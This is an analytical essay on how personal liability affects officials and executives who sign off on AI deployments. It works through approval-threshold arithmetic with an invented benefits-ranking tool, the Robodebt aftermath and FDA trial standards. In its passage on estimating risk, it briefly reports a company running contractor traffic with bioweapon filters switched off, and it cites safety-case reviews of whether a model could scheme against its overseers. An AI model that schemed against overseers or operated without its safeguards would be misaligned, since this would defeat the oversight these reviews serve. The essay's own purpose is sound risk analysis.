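# How personal sign-off liability affects the caution of AI deployment approvals

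## What a personal sign-off is and the two ways it can go wrong

A personal sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person that a system may go into use. The person who gives or refuses it is the signer. Engineers sign off on bridges and auditors on accounts, and many people now sign off on AI systems. Government officials sign off on the systems their own agencies run. In the United States, for example, an "authorizing official" accepts the risk of each information system before it operates. Regulators sign off on products that other people sell, such as medical devices that contain AI, much as they approve new drugs. Company executives sign off on releasing models that their own firm expects to make money from.

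Some sign-off arrangements put the signer at personal risk if the decision turns out badly. Supporters expect this risk to make signers careful, while critics expect it to make them timid, or to lead them to compile extensive documentation and sign anyway. Much of the disagreement is about what "careful" and "timid" mean, which is easier to settle for a specific sign-off.

### From test report to signature

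Suppose an agency pays sickness benefits and receives 50,000 claims a year. Caseworkers take the claims in order of arrival, and each claimant waits about eleven weeks. About 4,000 of the claims are urgent because the claimant has no other income. The agency's technical team proposes an AI tool that reads each new claim and ranks it, so that caseworkers reach the urgent ones first. The tool does not decide claims. It also adds no caseworkers, so shorter waits for some claimants mean longer waits for others. The top-ranked fifth would wait two weeks, the bottom fifth twenty, and everyone else still eleven. The director of claims must sign off on the tool before it goes live.

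The file opens with a test report. The team ran the tool over 5,000 closed claims, 400 of which caseworkers had marked as urgent. The tool put 340 of those in the top fifth, 40 in the middle and 20 at the bottom. Fourteen of the 20 were handwritten, although only one claim in ten is. If live claims resemble the old ones, 3,400 urgent claimants a year would get a decision nine weeks sooner than now, and 200 would get one nine weeks later.

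An impact assessment follows, covering the tool's purpose, the data behind it and its likely effect on different groups of claimants. A reviewer who had no part in building the tool then reads everything and warns that the agency has redesigned its claim form since the test claims came in, so nobody knows how well the tool reads the new one. If it reads the form badly, it could rank many urgent claims near the bottom for weeks before anyone noticed. The reviewer will not estimate how likely that is. The team offers to check a sample of bottom-ranked claims every week. The director, who now has the whole file, can sign, refuse, or ask for a fresh test that would take four months.

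The process in the invented file closely resembles a real one. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) told US agencies to test "high-impact" uses of AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, get comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency, and obtain a signature from the individual who accepts the risk. Vought presumes AI to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding who gets benefits. A team with a ranking tool might argue that the presumption doesn't apply because caseworkers still decide every claim, and an agency official can record such a finding in writing.

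The memo requires the assessment to cover the effects of not using the AI as well as those of using it, so the file should include the downsides of refusing. Vought also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the programme's results accept the risk. In the example, that means the person who would be blamed for a bad tool also gets the complaints about the eleven-week wait.

A similar tool already exists, though it looks for claims to end rather than claims to speed up. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) describes how New Zealand's state accident insurer uses a large language model to find people on weekly compensation whose payments staff might suspend. The insurer tried three versions. The first flagged roughly 80 percent of the claims it screened, and human checks found false positives. The second flagged far fewer, and the insurer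 settled on a third that flagged about half. Since the full launch in June 2026, the tool has sent more than 2,100 claims to staff for review. Somebody had to judge that the third version was good enough, and the director of claims faces a similar judgement.

### Naming, blame and liability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly: an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A signer's name on a form is only the start of this, because it identifies whom the forum can question.

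Australia's *Standard for accountability*, issued by the Digital Transformation Agency, requires every AI use within the scope of the government's AI policy to have an "accountable use case owner" but attaches no personal penalty to the role. The owner's name and email address go into an internal register. Agencies may split the role between business and technology staff, and owners may delegate the work. The last of the new requirements take effect in December 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). If an AI system owned by an Australian director of claims failed, she would be easy to identify, but any consequences for her would come from outside the standard.

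That other source may be blame or personal liability. Blame covers the non-legal consequences for a signer, such as a lost reputation, a lost post or an unpleasant public inquiry. Personal liability covers legal consequences that fall on the signer as an individual, such as damages, fines, disqualification or prosecution. The two can differ greatly, as the aftermath of Robodebt shows. Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and did not use AI. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and billed them for the difference. The method had no proper legal basis. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people.

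The victims' lawyers alleged that five senior officials had committed misfeasance in public office. This civil wrong requires that an official acted beyond their lawful power, knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it, and intended or foresaw the harm or was recklessly indifferent to it. The officials were not defendants. The claim was against the Commonwealth, which would have been liable for their actions as their employer, and the Commonwealth pays up to A$548.5 million under the settlement that Beach approved in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the first payments as due from October 2026, almost seven years after the scheme stopped.

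Individuals did suffer consequences, though mostly not legal ones. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve people had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who were still public servants. The fines are legal consequences, so they count as a small form of liability. Those who had already left could not be sanctioned, including Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, two former heads of the department that ran the scheme. The Commissioner published those two names and withheld the other ten, partly because publicity might make people lose their current jobs over breaches that would not have got them dismissed from their old ones. Being named in a published finding is itself a punishment, unlike being named in a register beforehand, which assigns a duty.

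No criminal liability followed either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission referred neither to prosecutors because key admissions made during its inquiry cannot be used in a criminal trial and the other evidence was too weak.

Four kinds of forum can hold a signer accountable, and they differ in what they can impose and what they tend to ask about.

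| Who asks | What they can impose on the signer | What they tend to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Reprimand, fine, demotion, dismissal: mostly blame | Whether the signer followed procedure and was honest |
| Court | Damages, fines, disqualification, prison: personal liability, unless the employer pays instead | Whether the signer broke the law, and often what the signer knew |
| Legislature | Hearings, inquiries, pressure to resign: blame | What happened to the public |
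| Press | Exposure: blame | What happened to the public |

What a signer answers for matters as much as whom she answers to. Bovens (2005) notes that an account may concern the performance of tasks, outcomes or procedures. If the director answers for the outcome, she is held responsible whenever the tool buries urgent claims, however careful she was. If she answers for the procedure, she is held responsible for skipping a step or ignoring the reviewer's warning, but not for a tool that fails after a proper review.

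The person who signs off may also be held responsible for whether what she certified is true. A proposal in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* would have an assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming that the department complies with the directive. If such a report is false, the person who signed it can get into trouble even if the system harms nobody.

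The Robodebt findings against individuals were almost entirely about whether people followed procedure and told the truth. The Public Service Commission stressed that nobody had breached the code by having an idea; the breaches were in what people did or failed to do afterwards, such as not seeking legal advice. Both corruption findings concerned people who intentionally misled others, in one case during the preparation of the proposal for Cabinet. According to the royal commission's account, which Beach quotes, the minister for social services signed a minute in February 2015 that recorded advice that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March the draft for Cabinet did not mention legal risk and stated that no legislation was necessary. The person who signs has seldom written the documents they approve, so their sign-off is reliable only if those documents are accurate and complete.

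### Two errors and their labels

The director can make a wrongful approval, which puts into use a system she should have refused, or a wrongful refusal, which keeps out or needlessly delays a system she should have approved. Her third option, the fresh test, counts as a refusal while it lasts. Based on the test figures, a four-month delay would leave about 1,100 urgent claimants waiting nine weeks longer than they would with the tool. Whether the delay is needless depends on how much she could learn from the test.

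Writers on regulation have borrowed the statistical terms Type I and Type II error, but they use them in opposite senses. In an article on drug approval from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a Type I error lets something harmful through and a Type II error delays or blocks a good product. Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, does the reverse, calling the rejection or delay of a safe and effective drug Type I and the approval of a dangerous one Type II. *Tensions within the FDA*, a short blog post from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), uses both senses. It defines Type I as wrongful rejection, then approvingly quotes the writer's colleague Henry Miller, who complains that officials avoid "Type I errors at any cost", by which he means wrongful approvals.

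A Type I error is the rejection of a true starting hypothesis, so the label depends on which hypothesis a writer starts from, and none of these writers has the statistics wrong. If the starting hypothesis is "this drug does not work", the Type I error is approving a useless drug, but if it is "this drug is fit for sale", the Type I error is refusing a good one. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this discussion uses the plain names, wrongful approval and wrongful refusal. Where the numbered labels are unavoidable, Type I means wrongful approval and Type II means wrongful refusal, which is the more usual convention in drug regulation.

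Williams and the Cato Institute article differ on what counts as an error, as well as on labels. Williams counts the approval of any drug with unanticipated dangerous side effects as an error, so only the outcome matters. The Cato Institute article ties the error to flawed decision-making. If the director signs after a good test on the new form, with the weekly checks in place, and the tool then fails for a reason that nobody could have found, she made an error by Williams's definition but was only unlucky by the article's. The article's definition is better for judging a signer, so "should have" refers here to what she knew on the day or could have found out with reasonable effort. The Public Service Commission also judged officials by what was reasonable at the time, though a newspaper or a parliamentary committee may be less willing to do so.

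### Who can see the mistake

If the director signs and the tool does misread the new form, the agency's own database will hold the name, claim number and rank of every claimant the tool wrongly ranks low. A reporter can find one of them, a lawyer can bring them together in a class action, and an investigator can trace the errors back to the director's signature. After Robodebt, the government could count the victims, and Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) quoted one of them, Felicity de Somerville. The benefits agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

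Suppose instead that she refuses a tool that would have worked. Over the next year, 3,400 urgent claimants wait eleven weeks, as claimants there always have. No database lists them, because nobody ran the tool on their claims, and none of them has heard of the tool. An analyst could estimate how many there are but could not identify them.

Williams describes patients in the same position. They and their families never learn that a drug stuck in the approval process might have helped, and their doctors tell them that nothing more can be done. The companies know, but according to the Cato Institute article they keep quiet for fear of antagonising the regulator or alarming investors. In the benefits agency, the technical team knows, and it works in the same building as the director.

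Williams, the Cato Institute and CEI all write as advocates of lighter drug regulation. They illustrate their argument about incentives with examples but don't establish how strongly officials respond. The asymmetry is hard to dispute, but it has exceptions in both directions. People who would gain from a refused product can make themselves very visible if they know it exists. The Cato Institute article, for example, describes AIDS activists storming the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters in the 1980s to demand faster access to new drugs.

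The victims of a bad approval can stay hidden. Warren Forster, a lawyer and advocate whom Bradley interviewed about the New Zealand tool, believes that thousands of people may not know that AI played a part in suspending their payments. An injured worker who gets a letter from a case manager has no reason to ask why the case manager opened the file. The director's 200 delayed claimants might be just as unaware, and assume that the queue was long. Identifying victims requires a record that ties the harm to the system, and somebody able and willing to read it.

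### Cautious compared with what

A claim that liability makes signers over-cautious can rest on either of two comparisons. One is with the same signer without the liability. Evidence about behaviour can show, at least in principle, whether personal exposure makes her refuse more often, ask for more tests or take longer. That evidence alone doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. Added caution may bring signers to about the right level if they would otherwise approve bad tools, but it does harm if they were already too cautious.

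The other comparison is with a disinterested signer, who gives a claimant the tool would harm the same weight as one it would help, and ignores the effect on her own career. She would still refuse some systems and approve others despite a risk of serious failure. A decision-maker's approval threshold is the highest probability of serious failure at which she still approves. The director is over-cautious if her threshold is below the disinterested signer's and under-cautious if it is above.

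The same approver can be too cautious about some harms and too lax about others. She might reject a tool over a remote chance of a mass failure that would reach the newspapers, yet approve one that quietly sends handwritten claims to the back of the queue. Identifying these errors requires knowing what threshold an approver with no personal stake would use, which the next section sets out.

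## Working out how cautious an approval should be

An approver with no personal stake compares what the public gains if the system turns out good with what it loses if the system turns out bad. Call the gain B, the loss L and the probability that the system is bad p. Refusal leaves everything as it is and counts as zero. Approval is then right when its expected gain exceeds its expected loss:

(1 − p) × B > p × L

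Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + L), and dividing by B + L gives the approval threshold:

p < B / (B + L)

If a good system brings a benefit of 10 and a bad one does damage of 90, approval is worthwhile only when the chance that the system is bad is below 10/100, or 10 percent. If the damage is 9,990, that threshold falls to 10/10,000, or 0.1 percent. An approver should then refuse a system that has a 99 percent chance of being good, because 99 successes worth 10 each would not make up for one loss of 9,990.

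A correct threshold can look too strict in hindsight. If an approver faces 100 systems that nobody can tell apart, 89 of them good and 11 bad, and B is 10 and L is 90, then approving them all gains 890 and loses 990, so she should refuse them all. Her decision would still be correct even if a critic later pointed out that she had blocked 89 good systems.

The director of claims can estimate B and L for her ranking tool by counting only urgent claimants over one year of use. If the tool works as it did in the test, 3,400 people wait nine weeks less and 200 wait nine weeks more, so B is 28,800 weeks of waiting saved. If a tool that misread the new form would send half of the 4,000 urgent claims to the bottom fifth and leave the other half where they are now, L is 18,000 weeks. The threshold is then 28,800/46,800, or 62 percent, so the director should apparently sign even if she thinks the tool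 will probably fail.

That looks reckless because the calculation counts every week equally. Someone with no income may get through eleven weeks on savings and lose their home in the fifteenth. If each extra week beyond eleven counts ten times as much as a week saved, then for the same tool and test report, B shrinks to 12,600, L grows to 180,000 and the threshold drops to 6.5 percent.

### Waiting, staging and recall

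The simple rule treats approval as a single choice, made now and for everyone, but most signers can also wait. With B = 10 and L = 90 as before, suppose that a test would reveal for certain whether the system is bad, and that the resulting delay would use up 1 of the 10 units of benefit. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × 9, since a bad system is never deployed. Signing now is better only if p is below 1/91, so the test lowers the threshold for signing immediately from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. The test also allows approval of good systems that the simple rule would reject. At p = 20 percent, for example, the approver should test the system rather than refuse it.

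Real tests are worse than this. If the test misses half of the bad systems, she should sign without testing when the chance that the system is bad is below about 2 percent, refuse when it is above about 17 percent, and test in between. Outside that range, the result could not change her decision, so testing would only take time, however careful it looks on file.

Delay has its own hazards, such as the eleven-week queue at the benefits agency. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares AI developers who pause early for safety research with those who postpone the pause until stronger models make the research more productive. Postponing the pause is better only if the extra protection later outweighs both the protection lost in the meantime and any added danger during the pause.

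Staging has the opposite effect from waiting because it makes an early start easier to justify. If the system goes to a tenth of users first, a bad one does 9 units of damage instead of 90. If holding back the rest loses 1 unit of benefit, the approver compares an expected benefit of (1 − p) × 9 with expected damage of p × 9, and the threshold for starting the trial is 50 percent. The threshold for full release is still 10 percent. This assumes that the failure shows up during the trial and that damage is proportional to the number of users. A model that could help one person make a weapon might do all its damage in the first stage.

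It also assumes that somebody will stop the trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, draws on research into real options, meaning investments that a firm can postpone or abandon. A sequence of decisions counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to choose later, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision left to make at the end. An agency that has moved its caseworkers to other jobs during the pilot has little left to decide at the end.

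Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model waiting and staging together. A firm decides, period by period, how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can never scale back down. It learns both by scaling up, which risks spreading something dangerous, and by letting time pass, which delays the gains. The firm also bears less of the harm than the public does, or collects more than its share of the gains. They prove that a cap on scale, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives the public the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows. If the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, the public does at least as well. This is a good argument for revisable limits over a single yes or no. But the regulator still has to calculate the right cap by solving the public's own problem, and somebody has to supply the gains, losses and starting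 probability for that calculation.

Being able to recall a tool reduces L. Suppose the weekly checks in the director's file would catch a misreading tool after eight weeks instead of a year. With the heavier weight on long waits, L falls from 180,000 to about 27,700 and the threshold rises from 6.5 percent to 31 percent.

Published model weights are the clearest example of a release that can't be recalled. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has copied them can run the model indefinitely. A company that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off or patch it for everyone, but once the weights are published, a patch reaches only the people who choose to install it. If hosting a bad model let the company stop it after a tenth of the damage, L would fall from 90 to 9 and the threshold would rise from 10 percent to 53 percent. Publication also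 makes the benefits permanent, which should be counted in B. The order matters most, because a developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but can't withdraw the weights after publishing them.

### Harm that a rival would cause anyway

Developers often argue that refusing is pointless because a competitor will release something similar. The formula can account for this if B and L count only the difference the signature makes. If half of the harm would happen anyway, L falls from 90 to 45 and the threshold rises from 10 to 18 percent. But if the competitor's product would also bring half of the benefit, B falls to 5 and the threshold returns to 10 percent.

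The argument that a rival will release anyway justifies a looser approval threshold only when the rival would replace more of the harm than of the benefit if the firm held back. That may be true of a slightly better chatbot in a market where attackers already have an equally dangerous model. It is false where harms add up, as when two flawed systems fail on different people. Two firms might also each be willing to hold back if the other did. If each cites the other as its reason to release, both release, and together they cause the harm they called inevitable. A signer should therefore ask for evidence that the rival will release regardless of her decision.

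### One standard for every disease

The best worked example of the whole calculation comes from drug trials. By convention, a drug that does nothing may have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, replaced that figure with the one that minimises expected harm to patients, given how bad the disease is, and chose the size of the trial at the same time. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.) An earlier working paper of the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method in full.

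The loss function includes harm in four places. In it, n is the number of patients in each arm of the trial, N is the number of people with the disease, c1 is the harm to one patient from side effects, and c2 is the harm to one patient from going without an effective drug.

| | During the trial | Afterwards, if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The drug does nothing | Side effects for those who take it: n × c1 | Approval exposes everyone with the disease to side effects: N × c1 |
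| The drug works | Each extra participant delays it for everyone: n × 0.00004 × N × c2 | Refusal leaves everyone with the disease without it: N × c2 |

They based c2 on the US Burden of Disease Study 2010. They added deaths from a disease to the years patients lived with disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it, which gives a severity between 0 and 1. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as c1 for every drug. They assumed a 50 percent chance that a drug works.

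| Disease | Severity (c2) | Best chance of passing for a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5 percent threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study and too loose for the other five, which were diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Those five accounted for about three-quarters of all cases across the 25 diseases. In the 2019 version, the best threshold is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. *A Deadly Caution*, a commentary published in 2015 by FEE, a free-market think tank, praised the study under a subtitle calling the FDA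 "far too conservative". The study's results support that criticism for pancreatic cancer, but they suggest the FDA is not conservative enough for diabetes.

These percentages are error rates for a trial, not approval thresholds, but the method also implies a threshold. A borderline trial result leaves the probability that the drug is useless at exactly c2/(c2 + c1), which is B/(B + L) with severity as the benefit and side effects as the loss. This threshold is 91 percent for pancreatic cancer and about 42 percent for prostate cancer. A regulator who accepted these values for severity and side effects should therefore approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless she was more than 91 percent sure it was useless.

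Few regulators would go that far, and the inputs are open to question. The 0.07 is an average over all medical treatment. For a drug with side effects ten times as bad, the pancreatic threshold drops to about 50 percent. The starting probability matters as much. With a 60 percent chance that a drug works, Montazerhodjat and Lo would let 51.2 percent of useless pancreatic drugs through instead of 27.9 percent. A laxer test might also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, which would lower the starting probability. The ranking of the diseases is more reliable than the figures, because it depends mainly on how severity compares with side effects. The ranking is enough to show that a single fixed standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

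### Arguments about B and L

People disagree about what to count and how much it matters, and one such disagreement moved the director's threshold from 62 percent to 6.5 percent. Every decision still implies a ratio of harm to benefit, even when people reasonably decline to calculate it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an invented organisation approves a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. If the score is a probability of failure, that limit makes sense only if failure is three times as bad as success is good. Montazerhodjat and Lo applied the same reasoning to drug trials. They found that a conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of passing an effective drug would be ideal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is rarer and milder than nearly every disease on their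 list.

The disagreement also matters less often than it seems. If the director thinks the tool has a 3 percent chance of misreading the form, she should sign under either weighting, and at 80 percent she should refuse under either. She needs to settle the disagreement only if her estimate falls between those two figures.

The formula fails for some losses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a deployment has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite. The threshold is then zero, and nobody may ever approve anything. By the same logic, refusing would be no safer, because it might block something that prevents a catastrophe, and the formula would have infinities on both sides. A very large finite L avoids the paradox but requires probabilities of one in a million or less, which no current test can support. For such harms, it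 makes more sense to set a separate ceiling on the risk and use the formula for everything below it.

Another objection is that the formula adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. This is partly true of drugs, since a patient with pancreatic cancer faces the chance of both a cure and side effects. It is much less true of an AI model that makes programmers faster and also helps criminals break into hospitals. The director's tool would delay 200 urgent claimants, who gain nothing from its help to 3,400 others. She can give their losses more weight, as she did with the long waits, or she can help them, for example by paying an advance to anyone who has waited twelve weeks. The advance is better because it lowers L for the people who bear it.

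Many people also hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so that a death from a drug the regulator approved counts for more than a death from a disease that a blocked drug would have cured. In a moderate version of this view, caused harm might count three times as much, which raises L from 90 to 270 and lowers the threshold from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. The formula can't represent the absolute version, which forbids some harms whatever the benefit.

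How much weight the distinction deserves depends on who is signing. A regulator who refuses a drug stops a willing seller from supplying a willing patient, which is hard to describe as merely standing by. The director, by contrast, would be imposing a tool on claimants who never asked for it, and her refusal would leave them no worse off than they are now. The case for giving extra weight to wrongful approval is therefore stronger when an agency deploys its own system on people who cannot opt out than when a regulator rules on someone else's product.

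### How well anyone can estimate p

For AI systems, p is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, partly because it is hard to decide which event it should describe. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the event is harm in one interaction or in any interaction during the year. If each use independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, five million uses make harm almost certain. The threshold formula needs the probability for the whole release, since B and L also describe the whole release.

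*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, splits the expected loss into the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm, and the severity of that harm. The director would need separate evidence for each: a test on new forms for the failure rate, a trial of the weekly checks for the safeguards, and data on hardship for the severity. The split is useful because people tend to test the model but assume the safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the AI company Anthropic did not run its filters against bioweapons requests on traffic from contractors. Any estimate of expected loss that assumed the filters were running would have been too low for those chats.

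Ordinary testing can't verify the lower thresholds. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 10 percent, a tester needs 29 independent trials without a failure. For 0.1 percent the number is about 3,000, and each trial has to represent the whole event, which might be a year of use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to estimate risk in much larger sets of questions. For each test question, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. They then took the ten highest probabilities and extrapolated to the worst question in the larger set. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 questions from 900, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

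An error of that size is harmless if the estimate is 0.1 percent and the threshold is 10 percent. But if the estimate is 0.05 percent and the threshold is 0.1 percent, the true risk could be five times the threshold. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, and the director's redesigned form is an example of how that assumption fails.

Where no test exists, researchers ask experts for estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how much AI adds to the damage from each. Language models playing the part of experts gave estimates for all nine, and nine human experts gave estimates for one, a ransomware attack on smaller firms. For that attack, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language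 models' estimate. The paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains that there is too little data on harm from AI to check such risk models against.

Companies that release the most capable models mostly state p in words. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A signer with a threshold of 0.1 percent can't tell whether "low" is above or below it. The evidence for such ratings can also be weak. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to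 cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the rating but found that the report's evidence, including a staff survey with too small a sample, did not establish it. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports of such automation.

Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that one of its models was incapable of scheming against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case didn't include an analysis of how much confidence each claim needed. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later analysis concluded that the tests only weakly supported the stronger claims.

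Rough estimates like these can still be enough to decide many approvals. If a benefits tool has a threshold of 31 percent and nobody puts its chance of failure above 10 percent, the director can sign. If the threshold is 6.5 percent and estimates range from 2 to 30 percent, the decision depends on whether she goes by the top of the range or the bottom. The formula doesn't determine which end to use, and a signer who fears blame for a failure has a personal reason to choose the top.

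## How personal liability changes the signer's decision

The threshold B/(B + L) applies to an approver with no personal stake. A real signer has a job and a reputation to lose. She gains c, perhaps as thanks, a promotion or a bonus, when she approves a system that turns out good. She loses d in blame when she refuses a system that would have been good. She loses a, which includes both blame and personal liability, when a system she approved fails. She neither gains nor loses when she refuses a bad system.

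If the chance that the system is bad is p, approval is worth (1 − p) × c − p × a to her, and refusal is worth −(1 − p) × d. She approves when the first is larger, which gives her private threshold:

p < (c + d) / (c + d + a)

This is the public rule with B replaced by her personal stake in approving, c + d, and L replaced by her penalty, a. The two thresholds match only when a/(c + d) equals L/B. If a good system benefits the public by 10 and a bad one harms it by 90, her penalty has to be nine times her stake. Because only the ratio matters, a signer with a large stake in approving may be reckless despite a heavy penalty, and one with almost no stake may approve almost nothing even if the penalty is mild.

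| Signer | Stake in approving (c + d) | Penalty for failure (a) | Private threshold | Against the right threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1 | 99 | 1% | Too cautious |
| Executive | 50 | 50 | 50% | Too lax |
| Executive with more liability | 50 | 450 | 10% | Right |

The official refuses a system with a 5 percent chance of being bad, although approving it would bring the public an expected gain of 5. The executive in the second row approves one with a 40 percent chance of being bad, at an expected loss to the public of 30. Adding 400 to the executive's penalty corrects the error. Adding the same 400 to the official's penalty would lower her threshold from 1 percent to 0.2 percent and make her error worse. A law that imposes one level of liability on everyone who signs off on AI would therefore improve some signers' decisions and worsen others.

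The official's position also makes her test too much. If a perfect test uses up a tenth of the benefit, the public does best when she skips it only if the chance of a bad system is below about 1.1 percent. If the delay loses her a tenth of her own stake, she skips the test only when that chance is below about 0.1 percent. Often a delay does her no harm, because nobody blames an official for asking for more evidence, and then she orders the test however small the chance of a bad system.

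Supporters of liability also hope it will make the official read more carefully and so estimate p better. The formula partly supports them. Suppose an afternoon with the file would cut the chance of an approved failure by one percentage point. With a penalty of about 100, that afternoon reduces her expected penalty by about 1, as much as her whole stake in approving. With a penalty of 9, which sets her threshold at the right 10 percent, it reduces her expected penalty by only 0.09. That may be too little to make her read, and a penalty large enough to do so may make her refuse too often.

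### What one person can lose

A signer's possible losses are limited to her job, her savings, her profession and, in the worst case, her liberty, while the public's loss from a bad system has no obvious upper limit. If the official's 99 already includes all of those personal losses, her threshold stays at 1 percent however dangerous the system is, even though the right threshold falls as the potential harm grows.

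| Public loss from a bad system (gain from a good one is 10) | Right threshold | Official's threshold | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 1% | Ten times too strict |
| 990 | 1% | 1% | None |
| 9,990 | 0.1% | 1% | Ten times too lax |
| 99,990 | 0.01% | 1% | A hundred times too lax |

The same person with the same incentives is too cautious about a benefits tool and too lax about a system that might do enormous damage. If c and d are fixed, more liability always lowers the threshold and so makes a signer more cautious. For ordinary harms it can make her too cautious, and for catastrophic harms it can reach its limit before she is cautious enough.

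The shortfall is larger for signers who profit from a release. An executive who stands to make $2 million would need to lose $18 million on failure for their approval threshold to be a 10 percent chance of failure. For a threshold of 0.1 percent, the loss would have to be almost $2 billion, and few executives have that much to lose. Bankruptcy law and the length of a human life limit what a signer can lose, and a legislature can't raise that limit by increasing the fine.

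In practice a is also an expected penalty, because the signer is penalized only if somebody connects the failure to her. If people trace only one failure in a hundred to the official, her expected penalty falls from 99 to 0.99 and her threshold rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. Her caution therefore depends on how visible her part in a failure would be, which is a poor guide to how much harm the failure would do. For example, the director of claims could refuse a tool over a remote chance of mass failure and still accept one that delays handwritten claims, since those claimants would blame the post.

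Time also weakens the link. A misread form shows up within weeks, but someone may misuse published model weights years later, when the person who signed has retired and three other firms have released something similar. A court would struggle to determine whose signature mattered. The harms that are hardest to trace may also be among the largest, in which case the cap and the tracing problem both make the signer too lax.

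### Who agrees to sign

The analysis so far assumes the signer stays the same, but liability also affects who takes the job. Consider two hypothetical candidates with the same stake of 1. One owns a house and has twenty years of career ahead, so her penalty is 99 and her threshold is 1 percent. The other retires next year and owns little, so his penalty is 9 and his threshold is 10 percent. The agency appoints the first. The legislature then doubles everybody's liability, which would lower the two thresholds to 0.5 and 5.3 percent. If the first candidate then gives up the post and the second takes it, the office's threshold rises from 1 percent to 5.3 percent, even though each candidate has become more cautious.

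Even if no manager leaves, the signature tends to come from the most optimistic one when a team can choose whom to ask. If a team can take its file to any of five managers, and each has a 20 percent chance of underrating the risk of a particular bad system enough to sign, the chance that at least one would sign is 67 percent. This assumes their misjudgements are independent, which isn't quite true of colleagues who read the same test report. Liability also gives the other managers a reason to step aside instead of objecting.

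Selection could also work in the public's favour. People who doubt their own judgement have the most to fear from a penalty for mistakes, and their departure might improve decisions. Because liability can change who holds the job, a designer can't predict an office's threshold from the penalty alone. It is unclear which kind of person leaves, and that probably varies with the pay, the insurance on offer and how often signers are actually penalised.

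### Officials who hear only one kind of complaint

The private rule takes d, the blame for a wrongful refusal, as given. For the official, d was tiny. Its size depends on who complains, and two economists have modeled this. Their models leave out legal liability and treat blame as a lost job or a damaged reputation.

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether an applicant gets something he wants, such as a benefit, a visa or release without arrest. The applicant deserves it in half of all cases. The official studies the case and reaches the right view with probability q, which is above one half. The applicant knows whether he deserves it but wants it either way, so he complains about a wrong refusal but not about a wrong approval. The official's superior can't tell who deserves what without investigating, and punishes the official if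 an investigation finds that she was wrong.

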